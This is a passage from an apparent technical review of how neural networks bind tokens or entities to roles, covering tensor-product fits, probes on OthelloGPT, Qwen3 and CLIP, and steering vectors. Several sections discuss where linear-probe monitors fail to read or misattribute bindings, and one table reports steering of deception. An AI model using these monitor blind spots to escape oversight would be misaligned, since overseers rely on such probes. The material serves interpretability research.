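If the filler vectors are linearly independent and the role vectors are too, so are all the grids f_a rⱼᵀ. Some matrix W then turns each grid into whatever v(a, j) the network uses, so the Tensor Product Encoder fits the separate code exactly. The vectors in Zhang and McCoy's encoders are long enough to be linearly independent. The filler vectors have 64 entries for 20 tokens and at least 128 for 82 words. The role vectors have more entries than there are roles, which Zhang and McCoy chose so that unbinding would work. The analogies and patches give the same results under a separate code, because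 the unchanged terms cancel there too.

The good fits show that the code is roughly additive, meaning that each token contributes a vector that depends on its position but not on its neighbours. They also rule out a bag of concepts.

A tensor product allows a further prediction because its positions share the same filler vectors. W can be split into one matrix per role, so that "scientist" contributes W_subject f as subject and W_object f as object, with the same f. Sentences about other people give the two matrices, and sentences with the scientist as object give f. Together they predict the vector for the scientist as subject, even if the encoder was never given a sentence with the scientist in that role. A separate code provides no basis for that prediction.

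Zhang and McCoy tested this by leaving six token-position pairs, such as token 2 in the first position, out of the encoder's training data. The networks themselves had seen these pairs, so the test was whether the way they represent a missing pair can be predicted from the way they represent the others. On sequences with at least one missing pair, substitution accuracy averaged 94 per cent. It was 100 per cent for both simple recurrent networks and lowest, at 82 per cent, for the GRU that copies. A low score is hard to interpret because the encoder is large enough to fit the training pairs without sharing anything between positions.

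They ran a similar test on the three embedding models, with seven nouns that never appeared as subject and seven others that never appeared as object. R² fell only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95. This is weaker evidence than the substitution results because a sentence with an unfamiliar subject still has a familiar verb and usually a familiar object, which keep R² high.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) applied the method to seven language models, using lists and sentences, and then studied GPT-OSS-20B in more detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language. The models' behaviour changed little when they replaced activations with the formula's approximations. A formula fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject also worked on sentences in which it was. The researchers conclude that language models are unlikely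 to have an independent vector for every word in every role.

They could also move a word from one role to another. In "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, and the model then behaved as if the input were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". If the formula was fitted on a word in both roles, the same edit would be possible with a separate code for each pair of word and role, so the pairs missing from the fitting data remain the better test.

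A good fit also leaves some doubt about which roles a network uses. McCoy and colleagues studied small networks of four designs, including transformers, that copied, reversed or interleaved letters. Using roles that give a letter's position from both ends, they got average accuracies of at least 97 per cent on these tasks. But those roles would fit just as well if the network encoded position only from the left, since the formula can give the same vector to all roles that share a left-hand position. A scheme doesn't fit well just because it has many roles, though. The 729 roles defined by a letter's two neighbours did worse than the 21 roles based on position from both ends.

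### A factored probe for Othello

Compression is another possible test. If a factored model still works with too few dimensions to give every pair its own vector, the pairs might seem to share parts. Lee and colleagues tried this with OthelloGPT, the Othello transformer whose board earlier researchers had decoded with 192 linear directions. It has eight layers and 512-dimensional activations, and it learned from 20 million games given only as lists of moves.

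The factored probe, rₛᵀB f_c, used 52-entry vectors for the 64 squares and two-entry vectors for the three states, and was 99 per cent accurate, as were the separate linear probes. Two entries are enough for three states because only the differences between their scores matter. The factored probe has 56,582 parameters, about 57.5 per cent of the linear probes' 98,304.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the linear probes simply contain redundant directions that any method could remove. They compressed the probes' weights with a truncated singular value decomposition, which finds the closest matrix of a given rank. At rank 80, with about as many parameters as the factored probe, accuracy was only 85 per cent. It reached 99 per cent at rank 120, with about one and a half times as many parameters as the factored probe.

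This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of factoring. The decomposition keeps the weights as close as possible to the originals, whereas training optimized the factored probe for accuracy. The factored probe also uses more of the activation, since B has 52 × 2 = 104 entries and the compressed probe has only 80 dimensions. The factored probe is a special case of a linear probe of rank 104, so a rank-104 probe trained directly could match it, using 104 × (192 + 512) = 73,216 parameters. Factoring itself therefore saves about 23 per cent of the parameters.

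As a control, Lee and colleagues gave each of the 192 square-state pairs a random vector and added up the 64 vectors for each board, which produces a code with no shared parts. A factored probe trained on these artificial activations also reached 99 per cent. The 192 random vectors in 512 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so the probe's linear map can send each one to any grid. The 64 square vectors also cause little crosstalk in 52 dimensions. A compact probe's success is therefore no evidence that the network's own code has factors.

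The control does make the geometry of the squares more informative. About 60 per cent of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board. Lee and colleagues then measured how well the row and column distance between two squares predicts the similarity of their vectors:

| Probe trained on | R² |
|---|---|
| OthelloGPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Random codes for the same boards | 0.24 |
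| Boards with randomly chosen states | 0.03 |

Some of the pattern comes from the statistics of the game, since the random codes show it too, but it is much stronger in OthelloGPT's activations. The square vectors are not unique, because one can transform them and undo the change in the probe's linear map, so the comparison with the controls is more reliable than any single value. This comparison suggests that OthelloGPT represents nearby squares in related ways, though a network could also do this with a separate vector for each pair.

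Lee and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the board. They chose an occupied square, either changed the owner of its piece or removed the piece, and checked whether the model's predicted legal moves matched the new board. The linear edit adds the probe's direction for the new state to the activation. The tensor edit adds rₛ(f_new − f_old)ᵀ to B and uses a pseudo-inverse to convert this into a change in the activation.

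Both edits brought the number of wrong moves close to zero on 1,000 test positions, even when they changed several squares at once. Lee and colleagues searched over a range of strengths for each position, so these figures reflect well-chosen strengths rather than one fixed setting. The results confirm that the model uses the board information the probes find. The ordinary linear edit did as well as the factored one, so the results don't favour the factored version. Lee and colleagues write that they are "not claiming that OthelloGPT performs tensor products", and leave open whether the model has separate subspaces for squares and colours.

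McCoy and colleagues also limit their claims about the networks they fitted. They compare their work to describing the structure of a complete feather without explaining how feathers grow.

### Storing order as size

A network can also record positions in a way that linear probes miss altogether. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to repeat up to nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30. The smallest networks gave each token the same direction in every position and recorded the position by its size. In a simplified version, the code for 2, 1, 7 is:

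h = f(2) + 0.4 f(1) + 0.16 f(7)

The decoder outputs the token with the largest coefficient, here token 2. It then takes that token as its next input and subtracts f(2), which leaves token 1 with the largest coefficient. Because each coefficient is less than half the one before, the coefficients of all later tokens add up to less than the current token's. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the decoder peels off one layer at a time.

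A linear probe can identify the first token, which has the largest coefficient, but not the second. If the probe uses the same scoring rule for every digit, a digit's score either rises or falls steadily with its coefficient. The top score therefore goes to the digit with the largest or smallest coefficient, and the second token's coefficient of 0.4 lies between the other two, 1 and 0.16.

Csordás and colleagues tested three kinds of edit, each meant to make the network repeat a changed sequence. The table gives the success rate by the number of entries in the hidden state.

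| Edit | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a subspace for one position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Replace subspaces for neighbouring pairs of tokens | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Add a difference of token vectors, scaled for the position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The larger networks have a linear subspace for each position, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. The smallest networks don't, probably because they have too few dimensions. Thirty tokens in nine positions need nearly 300 separate directions, while the onion code needs 30. The scaled edit also works on the large networks. Csordás and colleagues attribute this to gates that close one after another as the sequence goes on, an effect that scaling approximates fairly well. So a successful edit doesn't show which code a network uses either.

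On the 64-entry networks, a linear probe decoded the whole sequence in 1 per cent of cases and a more flexible probe, a multilayer perceptron, in 4 per cent, while a probe designed to peel off the layers managed 97 per cent. The linear probe did poorly because the decoder received its own outputs. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same size without this feedback, the linear probe decoded 89 per cent of sequences.

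Zhang and McCoy reply that tensor products can describe such codes. The simplified version is in fact a tensor product whose role vectors have a single entry each: 1, 0.4 and 0.16. In the trained networks the scale varies from entry to entry, and the edit that works has the form of an entrywise product, with s for the position's scales:

h + s ∘ (f_new − f_old)

The onion code is a counterexample to the claim that every position has its own readable subspace. It still binds each token to its position by multiplication, but its roles are not independent, so exact linear unbinding is impossible.

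Zhang and McCoy support this explanation with results from their own GRUs and LSTMs. The Tensor Product Encoder reproduces these networks' behaviour almost perfectly, yet linear probes cannot fully recover the tokens from their hidden states. The errors also fit the explanation. In the GRU that reverses its input, a trained probe recovers the last two tokens perfectly, but its accuracy falls steadily towards the first token, which the decoder uses last. A partly layered code would produce this pattern. However, Zhang and McCoy did not fit their encoder to the small networks that Csordás and colleagues studied.

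A good tensor product fit therefore does not guarantee that a monitor's linear probe can read the bindings. Csordás and colleagues note that onion codes suit sequences that a network recalls in order or in reverse, but cannot serve as a general memory that it accesses in any order. They suspect that similar codes could arise in language models, which pack very many features into a comparatively small residual stream, but they tested only GRUs.

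## Does a model use the bindings that a probe can decode?

A linear probe can miss a binding that a network uses, as the onion codes show. It can also decode a binding that the network doesn't use. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) reports a clear case of this in Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer language model.

### Two slots at one token

Bogdan and Lindsey built 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters with four sentences per character. Every description suggests one of 15 traits, such as brave, patient or organized. They took the layer 45 activation at each full stop and examined what information it contains about every character introduced so far.

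An ordinary probe names one trait per activation, so it can't give separate answers for Alice and Bob. Their *multi-slot probe* has four linear classifiers, or slots, which all the characters share. Each character e also has a router, a linear layer that uses the same activation h to decide how much weight each classifier gets. The trait scores for character e are:

z(e) = α₁(e, h) W₁ᵀh + α₂(e, h) W₂ᵀh + α₃(e, h) W₃ᵀh + α₄(e, h) W₄ᵀh

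Each Wₖ is one classifier's weights, and the α's are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts the classifiers and routers together, without specifying what any slot is for.

One slot came to read the trait of the character the text was describing, with nearly perfect accuracy. A second read the previous character's trait, also with high accuracy. The traits of earlier characters were harder to read, except for the first character's, which remained readable deep into the text.

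Overall accuracy was 30 per cent with one slot, 47 per cent with two and 56 per cent with four. The gain from the second slot is partly a result of the probe's design, because a single classifier must give the same answer for every character at a given full stop. A probe that read the current character perfectly and guessed the rest would score about 27 per cent, and one that read the latest two perfectly and guessed the rest would score about 46 per cent.

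The classifiers' weights are better evidence of two separate codes. The weights for the current entity and the prior entity had a correlation of only 0.11, so the two sets of classifiers read almost unrelated directions. Bogdan and Lindsey also measured how similar each pair of traits was within each slot, and the two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.34, so the traits are arranged differently in the two slots. A clean tensor product would use the same trait vectors in both slots and should give a closer match. However, a probe's weights are only an indirect guide to the model's code.

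A probe for "brave" trained on sentences about brave characters will therefore learn the current-entity direction. If Alice is brave and the text has moved on to Bob, that probe will not detect Alice's bravery at Bob's tokens, but a probe for the other slot could.

The same problem arises in conversations. When the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, the two main slots still followed the order of mention. Another slot held characters that the current speaker had introduced earlier, but no slot consistently represented the user or the assistant. The result was the same when the speakers described themselves. A probe that reads the user's traits on the user's turns may therefore read the assistant's traits on the next turn.

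### Which questions draw on the second slot

To find out what the prior-entity slot does, Bogdan and Lindsey used activation patching on short lists that give six characters one trait each. In their example, the characters are Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and Elaine, in that order, and Alice is tall and Bob is cool. They ran 200 trials for each task.

For the question "Who came after Alice?", the researchers made a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David, not Bob, came after Alice. They then copied the activations at Bob's and David's sentences from the second run into the first. The words in those sentences were the same in both runs, but the answer shifted from Bob towards David. Copying only the keys, which attention uses to select tokens, had more effect than copying only the values, which it copies from the selected tokens. This suggests that the model finds the answer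 by searching for a token marked "the previous character is Alice".

Questions about a single character gave a different result. In one task, the model had to say whether anyone in the list was tall. Alice was tall in the source run but not in the target run. Copying the activations from Alice's sentence pushed the model towards "yes". Copying those from Bob's sentence had almost no effect, although a probe should be able to decode from them that the previous character is tall.

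In another task, the model had to name the tall character, and the source run swapped Alice's and Carol's traits. Copying the activations from Alice's and Carol's sentences changed the name the model gave, but copying those from Bob's and David's sentences did not. The lack of change is slightly weaker evidence here, because Alice's own tokens still encoded that she was tall, and the model might use the prior-entity slot if that record were missing. The first task avoided this problem, since one record of a tall character should be enough for a "yes".

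The model does use the slot to compare neighbours. Bogdan and Lindsey asked whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits, using lists in which none did. Patching would have copied over any conflict that the model had already detected, so they steered instead. At Bob's trait word, "cool", they added:

Δ = 0.1 × [v(previous character is uncool) − v(previous character is tall)]

Each v is the mean activation at a trait word when the previous character has the stated trait, estimated from 1,000 lists. Adding Δ to the input of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made the model less likely to. Steering the keys and values did not have this effect. The MLP layers therefore seem to combine the two slots at Bob's token. Steering Alice's own trait instead made "yes" more likely in both directions, which the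 researchers interpret as general damage to the model's processing.

They chose the factor of 0.1 after informal tests. Stronger steering seemed to destroy the representation of Bob's own trait, and the model then called that trait "unknown". They steered at every layer, so even small additions built up. Reading two slots separately is evidently easier than changing one without disturbing the other.

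Whether a model uses a decoded fact depends on the task. A monitor at Bob's tokens could correctly report that Alice is tall. Changing the representation it reads might affect whether the model treats Alice and Bob as clashing, but it probably wouldn't change the model's answer about Alice's height.

### Two facts on one word

In most text, a model can find the answer by looking back at each character's own tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote sentences that make this difficult, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The word "food" comes after both people and both verbs, so the model can only link it to them at that token or later. They give the model the start of an answer, such as "Bob is the one who prepares", and check whether its next word is "drinks".

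The models had to answer four questions about each of 100 such prompts without reasoning first. Guessing between the two objects scores 50 per cent. A model that stores one of the two facts about each object and guesses the other would score 75 per cent, so even that score doesn't show that a model stores both facts.

Two control conditions used the same facts. One stated each fact in its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." The other put the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", which lets the model store each fact at a different person's token.

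In the results from April 2026, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on the original sentences. Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and the much larger Qwen3-235B also made regular mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistently correct. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, and did substantially better when the object came first. Object-first sentences are no simpler grammatically, so the difficulty is probably in storing two bindings at one token.

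Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how the successful models do it. These models might have a separate vector for each combination of person and verb, keep two slots at "food", or store one of the facts at the following full stop. Stronger models have come out since, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of the test. A model that can reason before answering may also avoid the problem by rewriting the sentence as separate facts.

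*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* gives a broader reason why intermediate records may go unused. It found that when a text describes events that change the state of things, models retrieve and combine the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than updating a representation of the world as they read.

### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

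If a probe decodes the correct binding when the model gives a wrong answer, an intervention might correct the model. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested this on lists that pair eight nouns with eight action words. After each list come 64 random tokens, and then a question follows about which word was paired with one of the nouns. A linear probe was trained to decode the answer from the activation at the final token.

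In the 14 models that made enough mistakes to measure, the probe found the correct word in 32 per cent of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 12.5 per cent for picking one of the eight words at random. To check that the probe wasn't just detecting which words were present, the researchers kept the list the same and asked about each noun in turn. The probe's answer matched the noun in about half the cases.

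When the model and the probe disagreed, they then steered the activation away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, without using the correct labels. In a version with six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 17 percentage points on average. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32 to 75 per cent. Random vectors of the same length corrected only 2 to 18 per cent of errors. The intervention also spoiled between 3 and 36 per cent of the answers that had been correct.

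This is consistent with the results for the prior-entity slot. Ravulapalli and colleagues read and steered the final token, where the model selects its answer. Their probe probably detects a candidate answer that the model has already retrieved, and steering gives that candidate more weight. The prior-entity slot is at an earlier token that the model doesn't seem to use for questions about one character. How well the method works depends on the task and the model. When a later instruction in the prompt changed a pair, the probe did little better than guessing on the model's errors. In a separate test on four small models from outside the Pythia family, with the layer and strength fixed in advance, steering corrected at most 19 per cent of errors.

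Even when a probe's direction affects a model's behaviour, the model may not use much of that direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used the features of a sparse autoencoder to examine a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They compared the 100 features most aligned with the probe with the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False", and found only 12 features on both lists. Removing 16 shared features changed 13 per cent of the model's answers, removing 16 that only the probe favoured changed 6 per cent, and removing 16 random ones changed 1 per cent. The small overlap is the more informative result, because the researchers selected the shared features partly for their influence on the output, so those features should have more effect.

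*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if a probe weights it heavily but it has almost no effect on the model's output. It finds that probes trained without a penalty on large weights favour such directions.

### CLIP's unused bindings

CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI, is a parallel case. It has one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To choose a caption, it compares the image's vector with each caption's.

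In 2023, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that CLIP often treats images and captions as bags of words. Given a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, it may prefer the caption "a blue square and an orange triangle". Other researchers found similar failures. These tests all compared images with text, so they couldn't show whether the encoders had lost the binding or the comparison didn't use it.

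In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested CLIP's image and text encoders separately. For each type of object, they trained a linear probe to read its colour or other attribute from the encoder's vector for a two-object scene. They also measured how often CLIP scored the correct caption higher than one with the attributes swapped, a test on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

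| Dataset | Probe on image vector | Probe on text vector | CLIP's choice of caption | Choice after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (coloured shapes) | 96% | 100% | 58% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals, attributes tied to position) | 99% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, attributes independent of position) | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

The linear map in the last column is a matrix A that multiplies the text vector before the comparison:

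score = image · (A text)

Koishigarina and colleagues trained this matrix on correct and swapped captions and left CLIP unchanged. The matrix has about 590,000 weights, compared with 428 million in CLIP. A linear map can't create information that the vectors lack, so the bindings must already have been in them. A probe on the image vector would have decoded the right colours even when CLIP was choosing captions almost at random.

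The probes' accuracy should be compared with a stricter baseline than the 12 per cent for guessing among eight colours. A probe that could detect only which two colours were present would get 50 per cent on PUG:SPARE. Probes can also decode some bindings from an untrained network. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained probes on versions of CLIP with random weights. The probes identified the objects in a scene with 71 per cent accuracy from images and 60 per cent from text, compared with 96 and 100 per cent for the trained CLIP.

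The map also raised accuracy on two benchmarks of real photographs, from 63 to 82 per cent for relations between objects and from 63 to 69 per cent for attributes. However, accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs by matching them to captions fell from 56 to 46 per cent.

A more serious limit appeared when Koishigarina and colleagues left some combinations, such as brown cubes, out of the map's training data. The map was right on only 1.3 per cent of scenes with those combinations, on a test harder than choosing between two captions. It scored 94 per cent on the same dataset when every combination appeared in training.

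Uselis and colleagues offer an explanation. They found that CLIP's vector for a scene is approximately the sum of one vector per object, which is why linear probes can read the objects. This sum explained 92 per cent of the variation in text vectors and 84 per cent in image vectors. But a sum of separate colour and shape vectors already explained 84 per cent for text and 71 per cent for images, so captions with swapped colours have mostly the same content. When the researchers subtracted the colour and shape vectors, probes could still identify the objects in 99 per cent of cases from text and 85 per cent from images, so the remainder contains the binding.

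That remainder doesn't seem to follow a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from lists of colours and shapes, then tested them on new combinations. The predicted image vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes, but identified the right objects less than 20 per cent of the time. CLIP thus behaves much as if it had a separate direction for each object. A linear map can match the image and text directions for red cubes if it was trained on red cubes, but that training doesn't help it match the directions for brown cubes.

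Other networks of this type can learn a reusable rule. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small encoders from scratch on artificial scenes. When they increased the share of the 125,000 possible objects used in training from 30 to 40 per cent, recognition of unseen objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect. The encoders that generalized best were those whose vectors fitted a formula that multiplies concept vectors, as binding schemes do.

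CLIP retains some kinds of structure better than others. As the number of objects in a scene rose from two to ten, the accuracy of the colour probes fell from about 90 to 60 per cent on image vectors but stayed above 80 per cent on text vectors. Spatial relations are harder to decode, even from text. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) trained the same kind of probe on CLIP's text encoding and on word counts. For spatial relations, the probe scored 0.07 on CLIP's encoding and 0.36 on the word counts. Word counts can't record which object is on top of which, so CLIP's encoder seems to have made even the relation itself hard to decode.

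## What does a steering vector do to bound content?

Suppose an activation holds the tensor product code for "the doctor treats the nurse", and a researcher wants the model to continue as if the teacher were treating the nurse. The code is:

E = f_doctor ⊗ r_agent + f_nurse ⊗ r_patient

One edit does this exactly:

Δ = (f_teacher − f_doctor) ⊗ r_agent

Adding Δ replaces the doctor with the teacher as agent and leaves the nurse's binding unchanged. To compute Δ, the researcher must know which role to change and who currently fills it. Lee and colleagues knew both when they edited squares of the Othello board. A steering vector is the same for every sentence, so it can't adapt to whoever currently fills the role. If the sentence is "the surgeon treats the nurse", adding Δ adds the teacher as agent without removing the surgeon, so the two have equal scores for that role.

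### Steering with an average

The usual recipe takes the mean activation over sentences that mention the teacher and subtracts the mean over sentences that don't. Suppose the teacher is the agent in half of those sentences and the patient in the other half, and other people fill the remaining places evenly. The difference is then:

v = ½ (f_teacher − f̄) ⊗ (r_agent + r_patient)

Here f̄ is the average of the other people's vectors. It is short if there are many of them, because their vectors point in different directions, so v is approximately f_teacher ⊗ (r_agent + r_patient)/2. Adding αv to E and unbinding each role gives:

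agent: f_doctor + (α/2) f_teacher

patient: f_nurse + (α/2) f_teacher

If the filler vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the scores are as follows.

| Strength α | Agent: doctor | Agent: teacher | Patient: nurse | Patient: teacher | Sentence with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | The doctor treats the nurse |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | The doctor treats the nurse |
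| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | The teacher treats the teacher |

The teacher becomes the top-scoring agent only when α exceeds 2, and it becomes the top-scoring patient at the same point, so no steering strength produces "the teacher treats the nurse". The doctor and the nurse also keep their scores of 1, so later layers receive a mixture of the old fact and the new one.

The vector is better if the teacher is the agent in every example sentence that mentions them, because v is then approximately f_teacher ⊗ r_agent. Steering with this v changes the agent once α exceeds 1 and never changes the patient, but the doctor's binding is still present.

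A researcher who knows which filler is present but not its role can compare sentences about the teacher with the same sentences about the doctor. The resulting steering vector is ½(f_teacher − f_doctor) ⊗ (r_agent + r_patient). At α = 1.5, the agent scores are 0.75 for the teacher and 0.25 for the doctor, while the patient scores are 1 for the nurse and 0.75 for the teacher. Any strength between 1 and 2 gives the right sentence, and the same vector turns "the nurse treats the doctor" into "the nurse treats the teacher". Above 2, the teacher takes both roles again.

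Swapping two people's roles is harder. Changing "the doctor treats the nurse" to "the nurse treats the doctor" requires adding (f_nurse − f_doctor) ⊗ (r_agent − r_patient), and the reverse change requires the same edit with the opposite sign. The average edit over a balanced set of sentences is therefore zero, and a whole-sentence code has no general vector for swapping agent and patient.

### Separate directions and tags

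The numbers are the same if each pair of filler and role has its own unrelated direction. A vector averaged over both roles contains half of "teacher as agent" and half of "teacher as patient", so adding it strengthens both bindings together.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to represent the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) generated dialogues in which each of two speakers had a randomly chosen emotion. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the user or the assistant, and dialogues between generic characters gave much the same vectors. Adding the current-speaker vector for anger at every token should therefore make each speaker angrier during their own turns. To affect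 only one speaker, a researcher would have to add the vector only during that speaker's turns.

Binding tags allow cleaner edits. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, swapping the tags on "Paris" and "London" swaps the two cities' residents without changing the cities. Both this method and Dai and colleagues' index steering require choosing which tokens to edit. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four common placements for a steering vector, none of which singles out an entity: every prompt token, the last prompt token, every output token, and all tokens.

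A vector added equally at every token cannot exchange two bindings within an attention head. Let x be the activation that forms the query and y the activation of a city, and write M for W_QᵀW_K. After steering, the attention score is:

(x + v)ᵀM(y + v) = xᵀMy + vᵀMy + (terms without y)

The terms without y are the same for every city, so they don't affect how attention divides between the cities. The remaining term, vᵀMy, gives each city a bonus that is the same whoever the question is about. To exchange the bindings, London's bonus would have to exceed Paris's for the question about Alice, and Paris's would have to exceed London's for the question about Bob. These can't both be true, so steering can at most send both questions to the same city. This result is only approximate in a real model, which rescales activations before attention and has further layers that can change the outcome.

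### When steering moves attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, call this side effect attention rerouting. They studied steering vectors that are added to an attention head's queries, where the effect is easiest to isolate. With steering vector r and strength λ, the score of a token with key k changes by:

λ (r · k) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in the key. Suppose that, for a question about Bob, London's attention score is originally 2 points above Paris's. London then receives 88 per cent of the attention that the two cities share. If steering raises Paris's score by 3 points more than it raises London's, London's share falls to 27 per cent.

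Attention is usually concentrated on a few tokens. In texts averaging about 250 tokens, Luo and colleagues found that fewer than 30 received 80 per cent of a head's attention. Steering often moved attention from these focus tokens to the rest, and stronger steering moved more of it.

They first tried removing the parts of the steering vector that change the relative scores. This protected performance on other tasks but largely eliminated the steering effect, even when they removed only directions that explained 20 per cent of the variation in the keys. Their proposed remedy, SKOP, removes only the parts that move attention from focus tokens to other tokens, and only in the heads most prone to this. It cut the performance loss by a factor of five to seven and kept over 95 per cent of the steering effect.

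Steering could break bindings by rerouting attention, since models compare tags through attention. But rerouting would also harm tasks with nothing to mix up, such as a sum in which the model overlooks one number. SKOP might not protect bindings, because it lets attention move freely among the focus tokens. If Paris and London are both focus tokens, a question about Bob could still retrieve Paris instead of London.

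### Steering one of two entities

Several experiments with vision-language models have applied steering to particular objects. In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) asked three models whether one object was left or right of another, or above or below it. They subtracted the mean activation for each kind of object, then averaged the results for objects at each location to get a vector for that location. Where the question mentioned an object, they subtracted the vector for that object's location and added the vector for the other object's location.

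At the best layer, this edit reversed the preferred answer in 75 to 94 per cent of cases when the models saw an image, and in 54 to 87 per cent when they read a description. Random vectors of the same length had much weaker effects. Like the exact edit for tensor products, this one requires knowing where each object is now. Adding the vector for "right" to both objects should do little, since the answer depends on the difference between their locations. Song and colleagues also steered the objects' roles in the question, again with opposite signs at the two mentions.

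*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that similar edits on photographs swapped a median of 64.6 per cent of answers. An edit's effect depends on its position as well as its direction. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) tested ten models and found that adding the correct spatial direction at a word that didn't name the object had almost no effect.

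These figures cover only the objects that the researchers meant to move, whereas the tensor product calculation predicts how much a bystander moves. Sofroniew and colleagues came closer to measuring that when they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of activities and added an emotion vector only at the tokens of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' Elo ratings, which are based on wins in pairwise choices, by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. The effect must have been larger on the steered activities than on the others, but any effect that reached both options equally would cancel out.

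*Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (2024) describes steering in image generators, where the effects are easier to see. One example uses an age vector computed from the word "person" in "an old person" and "a young person". Adding it only at the word "woman" in a prompt mostly changed the woman. Her sofa and plants sometimes changed too, which the researchers attribute to correlations the generator had learned. Starting the edit a few steps into generation reduced these changes. The generator also sometimes gave one subject's attributes to another, as it does without steering.

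*BindEdit* (2026) reports the predicted kind of leakage, although its edits come from prompts, not steering vectors. When an editing model was prompted to turn two birds into a teddy bear and a cat, the attention for each new object spread over both birds, and one of the new objects was missing from the result.

Standard evaluations of steering would probably not detect such leakage in language models. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering one behaviour affects 67 behaviours, but not how steering one person's behaviour affects another's. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) checks whether steering preserves general abilities and closely related properties, including under adversarial attack, but its categories don't include leakage between entities. The predicted corruption of bindings has therefore had little direct testing.

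### Changing the answer or the state behind it

A changed answer doesn't show that steering changed a binding. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built a task that separates a changed answer from a changed binding. They trained language models to read a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves.

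To change this bit, the researchers subtracted the model's average activation for the present value from its average for the opposite value, then added the part of the difference that lay in a 16-dimensional subspace, leaving the written text unchanged. The model computed its next state from the edited bit in 80 per cent of cases under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state that the model then used.

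Shih and colleagues then tried a *function vector*, a steering vector that makes a model perform a particular task. It produced the desired next state in 64 per cent of new cases, not far below the exact edit. But it was about twice as large as that edit, and only 6 to 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the bit. They acknowledge that later layers might still convert it into the right form. It is similarly unclear whether Bogdan and Lindsey's steering of conflicts between neighbouring characters changed the model's record of either character, though it did change whether the model reported a conflict.

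Function vectors can also be far larger than the changes the model makes by itself. Shih and colleagues studied one for putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and one for translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between activations on prompts that demonstrated the task correctly and prompts that scrambled it. When scaled down to that typical length, they had little effect.

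A large steering vector can weaken everything else in an activation, because transformers rescale activations before using them. In the teacher example, with perpendicular roles of length one, steering at α = 3 raises the activation's length from about 1.4 to 2.5. Rescaling then shrinks the doctor's and nurse's bindings to 55 per cent of their former size. Any other content would shrink in the same way, whether or not it was bound.

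### Which behaviours steer well?

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering vector for each behaviour was the model's mean activation under five prompts that encouraged it, minus the mean under five that discouraged it or were neutral. They added this vector at layer 15. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

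| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

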